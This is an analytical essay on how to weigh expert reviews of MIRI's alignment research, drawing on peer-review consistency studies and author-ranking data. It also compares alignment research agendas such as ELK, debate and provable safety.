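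Lewis found it hard to imagine a fairer or more favourable hearing for MIRI. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent over 100 hours on its agenda, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned experts in the field. Lewis thought that blaming the result on the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it much likelier that MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research. If it could not convince someone like Dewey, it had little hope of winning over the wider AI community. Even if MIRI had unusual mathematical insight, it would also need good papers, respect from other researchers or work with industry to show outsiders that the insight existed and to affect how people build AI.

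Lewis added that he would have sent the papers academics were most likely to admire. Soares answered that MIRI had published only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had set other conditions. He said that, to impress reviewers, he might have replaced the two papers on logical uncertainty with the grain of truth paper, which Open Philanthropy had declined to review, and one by Andrew Critch on Löb's theorem. He accepted that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer results.

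Part of Soares's account has held up. The conflict between the two papers did lead to logical induction, and none of the external reviewers could have foreseen that from the single paper they were sent. The machine learning researcher who later reviewed that result for Open Philanthropy was enthusiastic about it, which shows that an outsider could appreciate MIRI's best work and that Lewis's phrase "mystical tradition" went too far.

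Dewey's doubts are harder for Soares to explain. Soares expected better communication to make Open Philanthropy's staff more favourable, and if Dewey's doubts had come mostly from misunderstandings, clearing those up should have removed most of the doubts. Yet in mid-2017 Dewey could state MIRI's argument, agreed with much of it, and still gave the work only about a 10% chance of helping significantly even if it reached maturity.

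### How much a cool review should count

Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's warning that reviewers would probably be unimpressed either way. Bayes' rule shows what this would imply:

odds of progress after the review = odds before × P(cool review, given progress) ÷ P(cool review, given no progress).

The percentages in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Cool review if MIRI made progress | Cool review if it made none | A cool review multiplies the odds by | A good review multiplies them by |
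|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers usually miss progress | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 4 |
| Reviewers often recognise progress | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 12 |

Someone who began at 50% would fall to about 46% after a cool review in the first case and to about 30% in the second. Four of the five published external reviews were cool, and four independent factors of 0.84 would halve the odds. But Soares believed that all four reviewers lacked the same background knowledge. If he was right, their reviews were not independent, so the later ones add little evidence to the first and the combined factor stays close to 0.84.

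If, as in the last column, outsiders rarely recognise MIRI's progress and even more rarely praise work that makes none, their praise is strong evidence. The enthusiastic review of logical induction would then multiply the odds by four, or by about three if Open Philanthropy had asked five independent people and heard from one enthusiast. Anyone who discounts the cool reviews for MIRI's reason should give this one considerable weight, at least as evidence of progress on MIRI's own problems.

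Someone could estimate the true percentages by collecting old theoretical papers from obscure fields, some fruitful and some not, and looking up how reviewers received them at the time. A more direct test would be to have a random half of the reviewers spend a day with the authors. If reviewers lacked context, those who were briefed should rate good work more highly. The test would have to include weak papers with equally committed authors, because a day of friendly explanation might raise reviewers' opinions regardless of a paper's quality.

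Soares forecast how likely a good review was, but did not give separate figures for the cases where MIRI had and had not made progress, which would also have helped.

### When two committees read the same paper

Reviewers often disagree even in fields they know well. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how NeurIPS tested this in 2014 by sending about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of these papers, and the second rejected roughly half of those the first had accepted.

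The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. They agreed least about which papers to pick for special presentation. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

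Many of the split decisions were on borderline papers. When the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses were that the paper could have gone either way, 45% that the original decision was right, and 7% that the other committee was right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

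These figures roughly indicate how informative a rejection is when reviewers have ordinary background knowledge. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted and about 85% of those the other rejected. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds that the other committee had accepted the paper by about 0.6, roughly midway between the two illustrative cases. But this measures agreement between committees, and both could be wrong about a paper's value.

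The experiments are a good reason not to rely on any single review of MIRI's papers, including the enthusiastic review of the HOL paper. They are a weaker defence of the papers that received poor reviews. Random disagreement should make some reviews too kind and others too harsh, so it cannot explain why all four external reviewers of the papers on logical uncertainty were unenthusiastic. Soares's defence of those papers therefore requires that the reviewers made the same mistake.

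### How often a criticism is right

A reviewer can be a poor judge of a paper's overall merit and still find real faults in it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as correct if it was clear and the problem was really in the paper. On average, 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer were correct, as were 79% of those from the worst.

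When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. The rates differ partly because most criticisms were correct, which makes chance agreement on correctness more likely. Agreement was about equally modest on both questions by one common measure that corrects for chance.

A reviewer can evidently lack some of the relevant context and still be right about most of what they criticise. A limited grasp of specialised methods was one of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses and helped to explain their incorrect criticisms, but between 82% and 86% of their criticisms were correct. Those from GPT-5.2, the best of the three AI systems tested, were correct, significant and well supported 60% of the time, against 48% for the best human reviewers.

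Kim and colleagues studied published papers in established sciences, where people largely agree on what a good result looks like. MIRI was partly asking reviewers to accept a new idea of what counts as a good result, and the study offers little guidance on how well reviewers do that.

In this study, only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper, so different complaints are normal. The two external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* made mostly different complaints, but that doesn't necessarily mean that at least one misunderstood it.

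### What authors know about their own papers

Authors may know things about their work that reviewers cannot see. In 2023, ICML, another large machine learning conference, asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. A ranking avoids the inflated forecasts that NeurIPS authors gave, because an author cannot put every paper first. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of 2,592 submissions from 1,342 researchers. They then counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match reliably.

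Authors' favourite papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their least favourite. The next table compares these rankings with the reviewers' final scores, again using each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers.

| Average citations | Authors' first choice / last choice | Reviewers' highest score / lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 / 13.8 | 25.6 / 17.6 |
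| Rejected papers | 12.4 / 6.4 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this result depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first among their submissions but reviewers scored below the others. If each group contained about 280 papers, one per author, removing this paper would leave a gap of about 10 citations for the rankings and 11 for the scores, so the rankings would no longer have an advantage.

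The result for rejected papers is more convincing because no single paper dominates it. Reviewers' scores for these papers were almost no help in predicting how often other researchers would cite them, while the authors' rankings were still predictive. This is the best general evidence for Soares's side, since it suggests that authors can tell which of their rejected papers are worth more.

MIRI told Open Philanthropy that logical induction was more impressive than its older results, and the later expert review supported that. But MIRI could have been right about which of its results was best even if all of them were useless for making AI safe. Citations are also limited as evidence, because they measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, who may share its authors' assumptions.

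### What the reviewers said they did not know

Several of the 2016 reviewers admitted the limits of their expertise, as both advisers on the HOL paper did, but such limits did not always count against MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's collection of reviews, the second external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* believed that no earlier paper had dealt with unbounded delays, but the other external reviewer named earlier results that allowed for them. The second reviewer's gap in knowledge made MIRI's paper look more original than it was.

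Other gaps in the reviewers' context did hurt MIRI. One adviser suggested an easier way around the HOL paper's problem, which was to let an AI improve its parts separately. Soares replied that MIRI had already tried this and quickly found that it did not help, though he gave no details. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* could not tell from the paper why MIRI wanted such a strong guarantee. Soares could explain why, but his explanation depended on MIRI's unusual aim of learning to predict every computation that can be predicted.

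He thought the deeper difficulty was that choosing which problems to pursue depends on mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. He hoped MIRI's intuitions would become easier to judge as it solved problems or failed to. This was a fair test, and MIRI's later record supports his confidence in logical induction much better than his hopes for the wider programme.

The disclaimers therefore weaken the reviewers' criticisms of the mathematics less than their judgments of the papers' importance. A reviewer could see that the proof of Lemma 7 was incomplete without knowing why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty.

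Christiano's relative optimism is the most suggestive evidence that context made a difference. But people who already find MIRI's assumptions plausible are more likely to spend years on its problems, so the same pattern would appear even if his experience had taught him nothing about the research's value. A sceptic who came to view the work more favourably while studying it would be better evidence. The adviser who noticed a new link to safety after talking to other reviewers is a small example, though the review's overall rating stayed low.

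Dewey also had far more context than most outsiders, and he stayed doubtful. Christiano had turned to a different approach to alignment, so even his view is better evidence that the other advisers were somewhat too harsh than that MIRI was right about its agenda.

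## The case that the two sides answered different questions

A reviewer with all the relevant context might still think far less of a programme than its proponents do, because two people can agree about the research and disagree about the future. A programme's chance of mattering is roughly

P(its assumptions about future AI hold) × P(it solves its problem, given that) × P(developers use the solution, given both).

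The last factor is low if the solution costs too much, or if developers have an easier way to make their AI safe.

Suppose a proponent and a sceptic both think that the researchers have a 20% chance of solving their problem if their assumptions hold. With made-up figures for the other two factors, their estimates might be

proponent: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

sceptic: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%.

The proponent's estimate is 12.5 times the sceptic's, although both give the researchers a 20% chance of solving the problem. The totals alone don't show this agreement, so a reader could mistake the sceptic's 0.4% for a low opinion of the researchers. If that were the only reason for the gap, the sceptic would have given them a 1.6% chance.

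The formula leaves out the possibility that research helps even when its assumptions fail. If both people put that chance at 3%, the proponent's total rises to 6.5% and the sceptic's to 3.1%, and the gap shrinks to about twofold. It therefore matters a great deal whether a theory is useful for only one kind of AI, which was one of the points MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about.

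### Soares's diagnosis

On the review form, the advisers were asked to weigh "both probability of relevance and importance if relevant", but to give only one overall rating. Their assumptions are clearer from their comments in Open Philanthropy's collection. One adviser on the HOL paper thought people would probably train AI systems to reason well and have to learn from experience how reliable those systems were. The other expected AI to reason mainly by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and to use logic only where it helped.

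Soares accepted much of this forecast. He wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He also saw no disagreement about how likely people were, by default, to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought that two other disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's research priorities and the advisers':

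1. How hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Soares thought it was harder than the advisers did.
2. How far basic research can change which kind of transformative AI comes first. Soares thought such a change was easier to bring about.

The first disagreement mostly affects whether developers would need, and so use, MIRI's solution. The second affects whether MIRI's assumptions about AI would hold. The advisers asked whether MIRI's work would apply to the kind of AI they expected, while Soares hoped research could change what kind developers built. Both sides expected AI whose reasoning nobody properly understood, which the advisers saw as a reason to doubt MIRI's theory and Soares saw as a reason to develop it.

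Soares compared the change he hoped for to the shift from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. A small institute can't redirect AI research on that scale unless many other researchers take up its ideas. The academics' lack of enthusiasm therefore counts against his plan even if they underrated the mathematics.

He also denied that heuristics would make the theory irrelevant. A heuristic approximates an ideal way of reasoning, so if the ideal breaks down when a system reasons about itself, the heuristic probably will too. He shared one adviser's intuition that a system would avoid the problem if it judged its own reliability as people do, since people more or less manage to trust themselves, but he wanted a formal account of why this works. That left the question of whether anyone needs such an account to build a safe system, which was also his first disagreement.

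Dewey's 2017 estimate shows how much this can matter. He was unsure how far he and MIRI disagreed about whether the theory would apply to early advanced AI, and suspected that they disagreed more about whether other research could make AI safe. Someone who expected that research to fail but otherwise agreed with him would have kept his initial 20% instead of lowering it to 10%.

Other comments by the advisers fit Soares's diagnosis. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* listed four ways the paper might matter for safety. One was that the adviser had misjudged the result. The other three concerned how AI might develop: it might look radically different from an extension of existing methods, advance so fast that any forethought was valuable, or have almost unlimited computing power. The adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* thought MIRI was trying very hard to give an AI the right set of possible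 models of the world. This adviser would rather assume that people will get something wrong and make the AI robust to the mistake, and thought this would lead to a quite different research agenda.

The two sides were also sometimes comparing different things. When an adviser cited work on overconfidence in Q-learning as a better example of safety research, Soares agreed that it was a good place to focus. But he expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI would add more by working on problems they were likely to neglect. Both could be right, because the adviser was judging which research was more promising and Soares was deciding what MIRI should do.

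Even someone who doubts MIRI's assumptions might want a few people to work from them. A blog post quoted in the comments on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* argues that MIRI's research is useful because it relies on a combination of assumptions that no other group is exploring. Ten programmes that all depend on the same assumption will fail together if it is wrong. This argument supports modest funding for MIRI's work if MIRI's assumptions have a reasonable chance of being true.

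### The four programmes compared

| Programme | What proponents claimed | What critics denied | Factor that carries most of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations | Making advanced AI safe requires a principled understanding of how it reasons | Trained, heuristic systems will face the problems MIRI studied, or need its theory | Assumptions and use |
| ELK | A training method that survives every plausible counterexample may exist and is worth looking for | The counterexamples matter in practice; or, for Soares, ARC is working on the hard part | Assumptions; for Soares, solving the problem |
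| Provable safety | AI will soon make it practical to prove limits on the harm a system can do | Anyone will soon have a good enough model of cells, bodies or people | Solving the problem in time |
| Debate | A judge who can check only short arguments can get right answers to much harder questions | Debaters with limited computing power can always find the flaw in a long argument | Assumptions |

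Both sides were right about debate. The 2018 theorem assumes unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have, so people could understand the theorem and still doubt that debate would work in practice.

For ELK, the dispute over ARC's worst-case standard is partly about whether developers would use a solution. In the comments on ARC's prize announcement, a reader pointed out that ARC had rejected one strategy in its report, using AI to help people improve their own understanding, because of a counterexample that applied only if the method had to be competitive. Without that requirement, the reader said, the strategy might be a solution, though there could be other counterexamples. Another reader asked for an example of a method that ARC thought would work but had rejected only because it reduced the AI's capabilities too much.

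The requirement makes sense if companies will refuse to use an expensive method. Someone who expected governments to insist on safe training at almost any cost could accept a method that ARC counts as a failure. Two people could therefore disagree about whether ELK is solvable because they disagree about what governments will require.

One critic who knew ARC's assumptions well disagreed with it about the research itself. He had worked on theory at ARC for a little over a year and came to doubt that it could solve its problem. In one post of his series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argued that explaining anything interesting about a network required solving "capacity allocation", roughly the question of how to divide a limited explanation among all the things a network does. He thought this was extremely hard and that nobody knew how to do it. ARC responded by changing its research plan,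 which, according to a later reply in the discussion of the series, became much more concrete over the following year and no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation.

AI has become good at proving theorems, as proponents of provable safety assumed it would, so the dispute is now about the world model and whether anyone can build it in time. That is formally a question about whether the programme will succeed, but the answer depends more on biology than on the quality of the proofs. Someone who expects AI to do decades of biological research within a few years can agree with Dickson about what a guarantee would require and still be much more hopeful than he is.

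### Criticisms of the work itself

This explanation does not account for the external reviews of MIRI. Beckstead had told those reviewers to leave AI risk aside, so a different view of AI's future can't explain why they found a gap in the proof of Lemma 7, asked for natural examples or thought the bounds were too weak. Soares conceded much of this. He also named how well MIRI was carrying out its research as a point of disagreement, so he did not attribute the whole disagreement to assumptions about AI.

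The advisers' ratings are a better test, because the advisers were asked about safety and gave reasons. Both ratings of the HOL paper depended heavily on what kind of AI people would build. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* gave mixed reasons, saying that flaws in reasoning seemed an unlikely source of safety problems and that the paper's insights seemed no more helpful than much other work in mathematical logic. But the low rating of *Asymptotic Convergence* was based on the work itself. The adviser says in Open Philanthropy's collection that the paper did not make enough of a technical contribution.

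Some complaints about the work also depended on assumptions about future AI. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* thought that studying a real system such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would easily produce stronger results of the same kind. If AlphaGo rates a position as winning, it should also rate an earlier position as winning if it has a move that leads from one to the other. Researchers could study whether these ratings become more consistent with more computing power. This is a good reason to think MIRI chose a needlessly hard route, but only if future AI resembles AlphaGo closely enough for the results to carry over.

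Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress. Different assumptions do not easily explain this judgment either, because Open Philanthropy assessed progress separately from whether the agenda was worth pursuing.

Disagreements about assumptions can come from bias. People who have spent years on a theory of ideal reasoning have a motive to believe that AI safety depends on one, while machine learning researchers have a motive to believe that it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers thought that safety research was most promising when closely tied to the development of the most capable AI, a view that Open Philanthropy described as mainly an intuition. It may have been a good intuition, but it favoured the kind of research that some of the advisers did.

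Small biases also compound. Someone who overestimates each of the three factors by 50% will get a product about 3.4 times too high.

Neither Soares nor the advisers published figures for the separate factors, so nobody can calculate how much of their disagreement each factor explains. Written estimates would also have made bias easier to detect, because later events could have shown which side's assumptions were wrong.

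### What later evidence settles

There is more evidence about which kind of AI companies build than about the other assumptions, and so far it favours the advisers. MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible to them that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. If so, basic research has little chance of changing which kind of AI comes first, and Soares's second disagreement has gone mostly against him. MIRI changed its assumptions when the evidence changed, which also suggests that they were more than a convenient defence of its research.

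His first disagreement is unresolved. Someone can accept everything the advisers said about deep learning and still share MIRI's pessimism about alignment, because knowing which kind of AI people build does not establish how hard it is to align. Success with current systems is some evidence that alignment is easier than MIRI thinks, but MIRI's claim is about AI smarter than the people supervising it.

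Whether ELK needs a worst-case standard is also still a matter of judgment, because no experiment has shown whether ARC's harder cases will arise in more capable systems.

The evidence on whether researchers can solve these problems is uneven. MIRI's largest project failed, and a footnote in its 2024 strategy update says that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and would rather people first found ways to make humans smarter. A reader of the update disagreed, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it. This is a reasonable argument against giving up on alignment in general, but it gives less support to MIRI's own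 approach, which people had already worked on for years.

ARC's record is more encouraging. One of its researchers wrote in ARC's 2025 post on sampling that ARC had made faster theoretical progress that year than at any time since he first joined as an intern in 2022. This is an insider's impression, and it followed a move to a narrower goal, so it is better evidence of ARC's chances of reaching that goal than of solving ELK.

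There is the least evidence about whether companies would use ARC's method. The current plan in ARC's account of its research involves monitoring a model throughout training to detect structure as it forms and use that structure to better predict the model's behaviour. A company would therefore have to adopt the method before training began, and might have to pay for it long before it knew whether the model was dangerous. Whether companies would do so is a matter of judgment, because ARC has no finished method.
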